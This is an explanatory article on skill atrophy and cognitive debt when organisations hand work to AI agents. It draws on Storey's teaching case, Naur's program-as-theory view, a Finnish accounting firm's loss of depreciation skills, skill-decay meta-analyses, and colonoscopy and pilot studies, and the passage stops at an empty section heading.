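# Skill atrophy and cognitive debt in organisations that rely on AI agents

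## What do skill atrophy and cognitive debt mean in an organisation?

Skill atrophy is the decline of a person's skill through lack of practice. Cognitive debt is the gap between what people understand about their work or systems and what they need to understand to run, check and change them. Both can grow in organisations that hand core work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input along the way. At an insurer, an agent might read a claim, look up the policy, work out the payment and send the letter, while the claims staff remain responsible for the result. If the staff no longer work out payments themselves, they may lose the ability to do so or to notice when a payment is wrong, and they have little reason to find this out during ordinary work. The loss tends to become apparent when the rules change, something breaks,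 an expert leaves, or there is a withdrawal, which is any event that leaves staff without a tool they rely on, such as an outage, a suspension or a decommissioning.

In 2025 Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, taught an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. The teams moved quickly to ship features, and by week 7 or 8 one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected (Storey, 2026, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*). The students blamed technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software that save time now and make later changes slower or riskier. But when Storey questioned them, she found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

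Storey had encouraged her students to use AI to move faster, according to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026), an article in a trade publication for engineering managers. This went well until user feedback called for changes to the products. On one team, a single student had supervised the AI that generated the code, and the others could not follow it. Every attempt to change one thing broke another, which showed that the supervising student did not understand the code well either.

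This is a teacher's recollection of one course. Storey describes no comparison team that wrote its code by hand, and she says developers have always struggled to understand software, including software they built. So although the episode shows how easily a team can misjudge what it lacks, it cannot show how much of the trouble AI caused.

### Forgotten, never learned, or never understood

As far as Storey reports, her students could still program. They did not understand one particular system, which is a different problem from losing a skill. Three invented cases help to distinguish the possibilities.

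Skill atrophy, which some studies call skill erosion, is the loss of a skill through disuse. For example, an accountant who spent years reconciling her company's foreign-currency accounts by hand now leaves the job to an agent, and when she tries to do it herself during an outage, she gets stuck halfway. Her junior colleague, who joined after the agent arrived, gets stuck at the first step. His problem is a failure to acquire the skill, because a tool did the work from which people used to learn it. A refresher course might help the accountant, but the junior has nothing to refresh. Cognitive debt is a lack of understanding of a particular system, and it can affect people whose skills are intact. An expert programmer who writes code every day, as well as she ever did, may not know how a billing module works if an agent added it to the company's system. She can easily change a system she knows,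 but if she had to change the billing module at short notice, she could only guess at the consequences.

The distinction affects how each problem is detected as well as how it is remedied. Detecting atrophy requires comparing people's performance with their own earlier performance. Detecting a failure to acquire a skill requires comparing people who learned the job with the tool to people who learned it without. Neither comparison would reveal the programmer's gap, which appears only when somebody asks her about the billing module.

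*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population of AI users in which each person has two quantities. Cognitive capital, *k*, is the ability to reason, verify and transfer knowledge without AI. Cognitive debt, *b*, is the gap between that ability and what the person's current tasks require, which AI lets the person manage. In each period, the person chooses what share of the demanding steps to hand to AI (*a*, between 0 and 1) and how much effort to put into deliberate practice (*x*), such as deriving a result by hand. Using AI as a tutor that makes the person reason through the problem counts as *a* = 0. Atrophy is a fall in *k*, but debt can rise even when *k* stays the same, because a person with AI takes on tasks beyond their unaided ability. This distinction is a matter of definition and proves nothing about real workplaces, but it is useful for checking studies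 that measure one quantity and draw conclusions about the other.

The older word "deskilling" is used in two senses. Sociologists of work use it to mean redesigning a job so that less skilled workers can do it, as when a firm splits an accountant's post into data entry and sign-off and hires clerks for both. Many recent studies of AI use it to mean skill atrophy. A firm can deskill a post in the first sense without the accountant who held it losing any of her skills.

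### What an organisation knows beyond its people's skills

A company can become less competent over five years even if each of its employees remains as able as before, because part of what an organisation can do depends on how its people work together.

One such part is knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. If everyone at a logistics firm knows that one colleague in the Rotterdam office understands customs law, the firm can handle a seized shipment in an hour rather than a week. A LeadDev article describes how AI tools can weaken this knowledge. Junior engineers who once asked a senior colleague now ask an AI assistant, which often answers faster and more patiently. But the senior engineer no longer learns what the junior was struggling with, and colleagues no longer learn who knows what through such exchanges. The article presents this as a plausible account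 and doesn't measure the effect.

Routines are another part of an organisation's skill. For example, a payroll office sends its figures to finance at the end of each month, finance queries anything odd, and someone in payroll knows which oddities are harmless. Much of this rests on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often could not. A claims handler, for instance, may sense that a garage's invoice is wrong before she can say why.

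An organisation can also lose the reasons behind its past decisions. The consultant John V Willshire, in Artefacts' *Artefact 251* (2025), imagined a company whose staff simply carry out generated answers. When something goes wrong and the boss asks why they decided to do that, nobody can reply. Storey's students were in much the same position. Storey calls the goals, constraints and reasons that a team has not recorded in any document or test "intent debt", and reserves "cognitive debt" for gaps in people's shared understanding. Each makes the other worse, because newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody wrote down, and people who do not understand the purpose cannot write it down. For Storey, the team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely, but no one person has to understand everything, which software development has never required.

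### Naur's view of a program as a theory

Storey's idea that a team holds an essential part of its system in its members' heads comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own theory of how the program deals with some activity in the world, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. Naur borrowed this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do something intelligently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a payroll program can say which pay rule each part handles and why that part is as it is. When the firm introduces a new kind of leave, they can see what it resembles in the existing program and make the change in a way that fits the program's structure.

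Naur's best evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group took it over to handle an extended version of the same programming language. The second group received the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases they still proposed additions that made no use of the compiler's existing facilities, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of the first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later maintained the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the accumulated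 additions had made it useless. Naur describes a similar pattern in an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults largely from their own knowledge. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the original programmers resolved easily.

Naur therefore called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so people notice the loss only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. People worry about the same delay between loss and discovery with AI agents. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", though he conceded that a new team would seldom start with no knowledge of the old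 team's thinking.

Naur bases a strong conclusion on only two cases, drawn from his own experience or from people he knew. The compiler case is still persuasive, because the documents were full and the readers were motivated, yet they overlooked what was in them. Storey accepts the core of Naur's view, but he thought that the theory of a system could not be written down at all, whereas she finds it in documentation, tests, conversations, tools and increasingly AI agents, as well as in people. If Naur is right, an agent that documents its own work thoroughly does little to repair the team's ignorance, but if Storey is right, the documents help, provided that people work with them. Naur's dead programs had once had a team that understood them. He did not consider code that never had such a team, such as code that an agent wrote and nobody studied.

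### Doing the work and overseeing it

Naur's programmers wrote their programs themselves, whereas *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) describes how developers who work with agents increasingly review, refine and coordinate what the agents produce. These developers' task has become oversight, which means watching, checking, correcting or stopping what a system does.

The ability to oversee a task overlaps with the ability to perform it, but how much depends on the kind of oversight. A payroll supervisor can stop a run whose total is double last month's without being able to calculate anyone's tax. To find the wrong entries, she needs to know what a correct entry looks like, and to fix them by hand she needs nearly all the skill of the clerk whose work the agent took over. Even an excellent clerk cannot oversee the work with four hundred entries to approve before lunch. Approval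 also doesn't show that the reviewer understood the work. *Skills for the future software profession* points out that a developer may successfully integrate an agent's code, tests and documentation without knowing the reasons for the design, what it assumes, or which business rules must always hold.

Several terms describe how people rely on a system. Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool. New Scientist gives the example of writing a shopping list instead of memorising it; an office example is setting a calendar reminder. Offloading is often sensible. Storey contrasts it with what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's output with hardly any scrutiny. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's suggestion even against contrary evidence, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose on the screen even though she can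 see a reason not to in the patient's chart. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. For example, a warehouse manager might stop opening the stock reports after a year without errors.

### How "cognitive debt" acquired its meanings

"Cognitive debt" had a medical use, unrelated to software or delegating work, before anyone applied it to AI. Marchant and Howard used it for psychological factors, such as depression and anxiety, that may make a person more vulnerable to dementia. Boscheck, Luft and colleagues (2026) report in *Pathways to resilience* that this concept is now called psychological debt.

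In the AI literature, the first of two main senses of cognitive debt is mental effort that a person puts off now, with later consequences such as weaker critical thinking. In June 2025, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues published *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with and without AI and reported weaker connectivity in the group that used it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. *PAUSE* (2026) and a Substack essay also titled *Cognitive Debt*, which quotes the definition, credit the study with coining the term. The medical use of the term contradicts that claim. So does Willshire, who says that he began writing about cognitive debt in late April 2025, before the study appeared, and had in mind a burden on a whole organisation more than an effect on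 one brain.

Researchers still use the term "cognitive debt" for individuals too. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students repeatedly delegate mental work to AI, may become less able to do it alone, and then need AI more. This kind of debt is hard to distinguish from skill atrophy or from never having learned the skill.

Software developers gave the phrase its second sense. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Højberg used it in an essay about colleagues who submit AI-written code they have barely read, and Storey dates her own first use to the same month. Her blog posts of February 2026 made it popular. Willison (2026), a programmer with a well-known blog, called the first of these posts the best explanation of the term he had seen. He added that he had got lost in his own projects after prompting AI to write whole features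 and not reviewing the code. Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of a team and its project: the erosion of shared understanding of a software system over time. By November, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) had widened this to "absence or erosion", which also covers code that nobody on the team ever understood.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes two senses, one a decline in individuals and the other a property of teams. Willison's case fits neither sense neatly. He was working on his own projects, so there was no team whose understanding could erode, and he does not complain of having become a worse programmer. He lost his grasp of particular systems. LeadDev reports Storey's view that there is no such thing as "my cognitive debt", but a lone developer with an agent seems able to accumulate it. It is more useful to ask whether someone has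 lost general ability or an understanding of a specific piece of work.

Some developers doubt that the term "cognitive debt" is needed. Storey reports an objection from Michael Würsch, who sees only a failure of ordinary engineering discipline, which clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough testing ought to prevent. Storey agrees in principle, and she concedes in her paper that the debt is not new. But she argues that AI makes it easy to produce new structure, so a system can change faster than even a disciplined team can follow.

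Nobody needs to understand everything, however, and a definition of cognitive debt has to allow for that. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of software engineers' discussions, calls the concept loosely defined and defines it as the gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding that current or future work requires. Some work requires little. Willison gives the example of code that only fetches data and passes it on in a standard format, where a developer can guess how it works and glance over it to be sure. Developers need to understand the core of an application better, because they have to reason about it to plan new features. Since the definition includes future work, the size of a debt depends partly on future events. A team may never need to understand its billing module, but its debt would be large if the tax rules changed while the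 agent was unavailable.

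## How does a team forget work that software does for it?

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees dropped the program that managed its clients' fixed assets, and its accountants found that they could not do the work by hand. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case and proposes a model of how reliance on software can reinforce itself. It calls the firm AccComp and the program FAMSyst, and uses pseudonyms for the people interviewed. An earlier paper on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), differs on a few points.

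The researchers came across the problem by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 accountants and managers at AccComp about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets now that the program was gone. The researchers then talked to two people at the company that sold FAMSyst and to a director of the national association of accounting firms, and went back to AccComp for more interviews until September 2020. In total they held 25 interviews with 16 people. To avoid leading the accountants, they did not use the term "skill erosion" unless an interviewee brought it up.

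### The task and the software

A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset, such as a building or a machine, over the years it uses the asset, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation on its tax return. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe "shelf depreciation", which a company records in its accounts but claims for tax only later. If a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost each year in its accounts but claims only €15,000 for tax, the two records differ by €20,000 after four years, and somebody has to keep track of where the difference came from. If nobody adjusts such differences for several years, the total can be large and very hard to trace. AccComp's clients included energy companies with large and complicated assets. The tax office's rules gave little practical help with the forms, so accountants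 learned the task mainly by doing it.

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand. With FAMSyst, they entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program then calculated the depreciation for the accounts and for tax, allocated the differences between them, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also supplied text for answering questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. According to the 2018 account, AccComp used the program for over a decade, but according to the fuller 2023 paper, it used it from 2008 to 2015, which is seven years.

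AccComp took some precautions. It made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside courses and then taught the material to colleagues in internal training. The program also had a help function that explained the logic behind each step. But Amy, one of the accountants, recalled tuning out during the internal training because she thought the program would handle any rule changes anyway. The accountants seldom opened the explanations, and nobody tested what they still knew.

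### What the accountants could no longer do

AccComp's senior managers dropped FAMSyst because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage depreciation in Excel. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise with them.

Before the change, the accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old one did. One of them later recalled talk of leaving out a "luxury feature", which allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been making the allocations. Amy said they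 "kind of didn't even know" that FAMSyst had been doing this or that anyone needed to. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures from then on. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant, Donna, said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

The team members and senior managers had different gaps in their knowledge. Sue had been at AccComp for 15 years and had known the task well before FAMSyst arrived, so hers is a case of skill atrophy. Amy joined at about the time the firm introduced the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that one of their two main informants had never done the task without FAMSyst and so had no manual skill to lose, and the 2023 paper attributes that informant's words to Amy. She had not acquired the skill, although the 2023 paper counts this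 as skill erosion too, because its definition covers skills that software kept people from developing. The senior managers did not realise how much of the task was built into the program they were removing, which is cognitive debt.

This makes the case weaker evidence of forgetting than it first appears. But it does show that some members of a team can gradually lose a skill while others never learn it, without anyone telling the two problems apart.

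### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with "shifting the burden", a pattern the management writer Peter Senge used to describe how sensible short-term fixes sometimes backfire. A problem has a quick remedy that treats the symptom and a slower one that deals with the cause. For example, a tired person can drink coffee or start sleeping properly. Coffee works at once, so the person feels less need to change their habits, keeps sleeping badly and comes to depend on coffee. Senge did not object to quick remedies, but he thought people should combine them with the slower ones.

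At AccComp the problem was that fixed-asset work was a burden. The slow remedy was to do the work attentively until it became easier. The researchers call this "mindful conduction" and divide it into three parts:

- Activity awareness: following the steps of the task, either by carrying them out or by watching how the software does so.
- Competence maintenance: keeping up with tax law and professional guidance.
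- Output assessment: checking that a report is right before it goes to the tax office.

An accountant who does all this gradually becomes more skilled, and the work becomes less of a burden. Handing the task to FAMSyst reduced the burden immediately. In system dynamics, the researchers' modelling method, each of these remedies forms a balancing loop, because a heavier burden prompts a response that reduces it.

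The quick remedy had the side effect of making the accountants complacent, because FAMSyst kept working. Sue said she saw "no danger" because the program worked. Complacency weakened all three parts of attentive work. The accountants stopped thinking about how the program arrived at its figures, lost interest in changes to the law, and sent its reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked a question, an accountant called Mary pasted in the answer that FAMSyst had prepared. As the accountants worked less attentively, their skill declined. The task would then have been harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the program. The researchers call this a reinforcing loop, because each cycle pushes the team further in the same direction.

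The managers' decisions fed a similar loop. FAMSyst freed the accountants for other work, so the firm could do more with the same staff. The managers saw this benefit and no drawback, and had no business reason to insist that people keep up their skills. They required the key user to attend outside courses but only encouraged everyone else to. This again led to less attentive work, less skill and more reliance on the software.

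In the researchers' model, reliance also grows when software seldom fails and can handle complicated cases. More surprisingly, it grows when the software provides explanations. Reading these helps an accountant understand the task, but accountants at AccComp were reassured just by knowing the explanations were available. Outside pressure can limit reliance. For example, a hospital may have to maintain its doctors' skills because the public and the profession expect it to, however well its software performs.

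The evidence is better for some links in the model than for others. The accountants themselves described how trusting FAMSyst made them stop checking and learning. It is harder to establish that losing skills then made them rely on the program more, because they already trusted it so much. The best sign of this came after 2015, when they pleaded with the managers to build automatic functions into the new system, but they might have done so just because the manual work was tedious. The model also gives only the direction of each effect, without rates or quantities, and the researchers say they cannot tell when the skills were lost.

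The researchers presented the model to four people at two other accounting companies to test whether it made sense outside AccComp. All four thought skill erosion was a real problem and recognised much of the model from their own work. This suggests that practitioners find the model plausible, but the four had received a written explanation of it beforehand, and none of them had measured anyone's skill.

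### Why nobody noticed

Before 2008, an accountant who misunderstood a rule would sooner or later hear from the tax office. FAMSyst removed most of the errors and unclear entries that led to these routine exchanges, and the accountants then had little contact with the tax office. This looked like an improvement to them, but they had lost a source of feedback about their own knowledge. Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about the reports, because the reports were correct. FAMSyst now applied the depreciation rules, so the accountant's own understanding no longer affected whether a report was correct.

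The managers did not notice the loss of knowledge either. They could see that the work was efficient, but they did not assess anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. John, the team leader, knew the task well and had been enthusiastic about FAMSyst. He said that they had not recognised the risk at the time, and that all was well as long as they had the program. Carol, who ran the unit and was highly proficient in the task, discovered the problem only after the program was gone. When she asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

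The law was changing too. Even if an accountant remembered everything she had known in 2008, her skills would have been out of date by 2015, and she would have had no way to notice this from her daily work.

John's remark also raises the possibility that the loss would never have mattered if AccComp had kept FAMSyst. The accounting manager quoted in the 2018 paper welcomed the return to understanding the work, but he also said that margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the way to go. The firm was not clearly wrong to let an expensive manual skill decline. Its clearer mistake was to remove the software without first checking whether anybody could do the work without it.

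### How the firm rebuilt the skill

The accountants started with an offline copy of FAMSyst, in which they could still open old client records. They extracted forms from it into Excel and worked backwards to see how the program had reached its figures. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law, and worked through difficult cases together. AccComp paid the vendor's consultants to help with the hardest ones.

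The managers now made training compulsory. They held internal workshops built around example cases, sent the accountants on courses at the Chamber of Commerce, and had them write manuals so that the firm would not have to rediscover everything. Carol changed how the team shared its knowledge. The team leader would no longer always say what was right, and accountants would turn to him only when their colleagues could not help.

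By the middle of 2017, roughly two years after they lost FAMSyst, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Mary said she no longer had to consult the instructions all the time. But relearning had taken a lot of working time. One accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and was unhappy about it. John called the period "excruciating". AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive steps again, this time intending its accountants to keep their understanding of the task.

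The recovery is encouraging, but it depended on luck. The old program still opened, its vendor was still in business and willing to help, and the firm employed a few people who had once known the work. The evidence for the recovery is also only the accountants' own account, since nobody tested them before, during or after the seven years with FAMSyst.

### Which skills fade fastest without practice

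Psychologists have measured the loss of unused skills more directly, by training people, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 such results in a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many studies. They expressed each loss as an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average score at the later test − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

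A *d* of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Across all the studies the average was −0.95, a large loss. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75). The gap between accuracy (−1.00) and speed (−0.32) was larger still. If the same holds at work, somebody who returns to a task after a long break may work at nearly the old pace but make many more mistakes, and a manager who looks only at how much gets done would miss them.

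The figures for long breaks are less reliable. Arthur and colleagues report a loss of −1.4 after more than a year in their summary but −1.27 in their table of results, and only three of the 178 results come from breaks that long. More than half come from breaks of a week or less. They also write that after a year people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but this misreads the statistic. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.4 means that the average person's later score was lower than about 92% of the scores people got just after training. It does not measure how much of the skill remained.

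A newer and much larger synthesis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and treats the length of the break as a continuous quantity. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. In both reviews, accuracy declined faster than speed. However, the newer review includes only skills that involve movement, which accountants hardly use when they calculate depreciation.

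Research closer to ordinary jobs has found smaller or less regular losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects, found an average effect of −0.38 and no clear linear relation between the length of the break and the loss. In medicine, how fast skills decline depends heavily on the procedure. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, found that skill in defibrillation declined within four to six months of training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasted for over a year. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, though the estimate for errors was very imprecise.

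We cannot tell from these studies how fast Sue's skill declined. Most of the medical research tested novices or recent graduates, and 88% of the results in the 1998 meta-analysis came from laboratories, whereas Sue had years of practice at work. According to many earlier reviews, practising well beyond first success protects a skill, but Arthur and colleagues found little difference in the 30 results that allowed them to check. Sue also kept doing some fixed-asset work, entering prices and sending reports, while the people in these experiments stopped practising. That work may have preserved some of her knowledge, or may have made her think she still had it. Experiments that give people an AI tool and then take it away are closer to her situation.

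One detail of the 1998 results does fit AccComp. People lost about twice as much skill when the conditions of the later test differed from those in training (−2.07 against −0.94). This is weak evidence, because only four results came from changed conditions. But a firm that loses its software usually has to work in a new way. AccComp's accountants had to use spreadsheets for a task they half remembered, under rules that had changed since they last did it by hand.

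### How far the case applies to AI agents

AccComp is one firm, and only four of the people interviewed there had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Their accounts agreed, but in 2020 they were recalling events from as far back as 2008. Some of the trouble may also have had other causes. The accountants suddenly had much more manual work and had lost their key user, so even a skilled team might have made mistakes. To separate these effects from the loss of skill, researchers would need to compare AccComp with similar firms that kept the software, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested in 2018, or with firms that had never used it.

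Unlike an AI agent, FAMSyst followed fixed rules that its vendor had written for one narrow task, which made the recovery easier in at least two ways. The same asset always produced the same figures, so the accountants could work out from a finished report how the program had arrived at it. An agent built on a language model may do the same job differently the next time, and its stated reasons may not match how it reached the answer. If it leaves a spreadsheet with working formulas, staff can at least inspect those. AccComp could also telephone the vendor's consultants, who knew depreciation law thoroughly, whereas a company that sells a general-purpose agent may employ nobody who does.

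An agent can also take over more of the job than FAMSyst did. FAMSyst still needed an accountant to enter each asset and choose a depreciation method, whereas an agent might read the invoice, choose the method, file the report and answer the tax office. The accountant would then lose even the little practice that FAMSyst left her.

Errors complicate the comparison, because FAMSyst was almost always right, and in the researchers' model this reliability is one reason people stopped paying attention. If an agent makes more mistakes, its users might stay more alert and keep more of their skill. But they would also need that skill every day to catch the mistakes, while AccComp's accountants could manage without it until 2015. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people notice the errors, and research on automation bias suggests they may not do so reliably.

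Agents could help an accountant relearn a task by teaching it to her or checking her attempts. But FAMSyst also offered explanations, though simpler ones, and hardly anyone read them while the program was doing the work. A firm that loses its agent might also be able to switch to another, whereas AccComp had to fall back on Excel. Switching would avoid much of the disruption, but the firm's accountants would still be signing tax reports they could not check.

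## How much skill do people lose when AI does part of their work?

People who work with AI can produce good results that they could not produce alone, so researchers who want to measure skill have to take the tool away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for a person's unaided ability before a period of AI use and *K*₁ for the same ability afterwards. The change is then:

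Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Δ*K* is negative when a skill atrophies, but it may still be positive when someone fails to acquire a skill, because a person who learns a job with AI can improve and still end up well behind a colleague who learned it without AI. Some of the best-known studies measure how hard people think while using AI, rather than either kind of skill deficit. Low effort may reduce people's skill in the long run, but they may still be able to do the job perfectly well soon afterwards.

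### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more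 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69). If AI caused the whole fall, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

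### What else could have lowered the rate

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, and a lot changed in Poland. The country suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why over a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

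One figure from the study makes these other causes more plausible. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors who had it switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Such software normally raises detection by about 8 percentage points, according to a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The doctors' skill may have declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it. But it's also possible that hurry or a different mix of patients lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, and that the AI helped a little when it was.

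Budzyń and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They conclude that the randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors who worked without AI on one day often used it on another. If using AI made them worse at working without it, the trials compared AI with doctors whose skills had already declined.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be chance. The two centres that started with the highest rates saw the largest falls. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because an unusually high figure is often partly luck and the next one tends to be lower.

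Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues offers some support for this, as people's eyes travelled less across the image when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the software's markings may search less thoroughly without them, even though she could still search properly if she tried. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may also have focused less on spotting growths and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities that the clinic needs when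 the AI is off or wrong.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, three of the study's authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers. Journalists were less careful. Lenharo (2026), for example, wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", although the same article quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, as saying that more studies are needed.

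### What happened when clinics took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after the clinic removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure is less reliable than counting adenomas, because the doctors estimated polyp size themselves and the researchers did not use laboratory results to confirm what each polyp was.

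The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was gone. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The AI therefore helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, because it did not improve their results even when they were using it.

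But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker still. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, which might have hidden a loss.

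Neither study followed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of time. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, cited in the Norwegian paper, has the same problem. It found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their clinic introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly measured clinicians' skill after exposure to AI.

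### Which flying skills pilots kept

Researchers have worried for much longer about pilots, who spend much of a flight supervising automatic systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

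The researchers had no record of how well these pilots flew before they got used to automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But the result fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that people who stop practising lose more of their performance on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. It also suggests why a firm might miss the problem. A pilot who can still land smoothly by hand seems competent, and his weak navigation shows only if somebody switches off the map.

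### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

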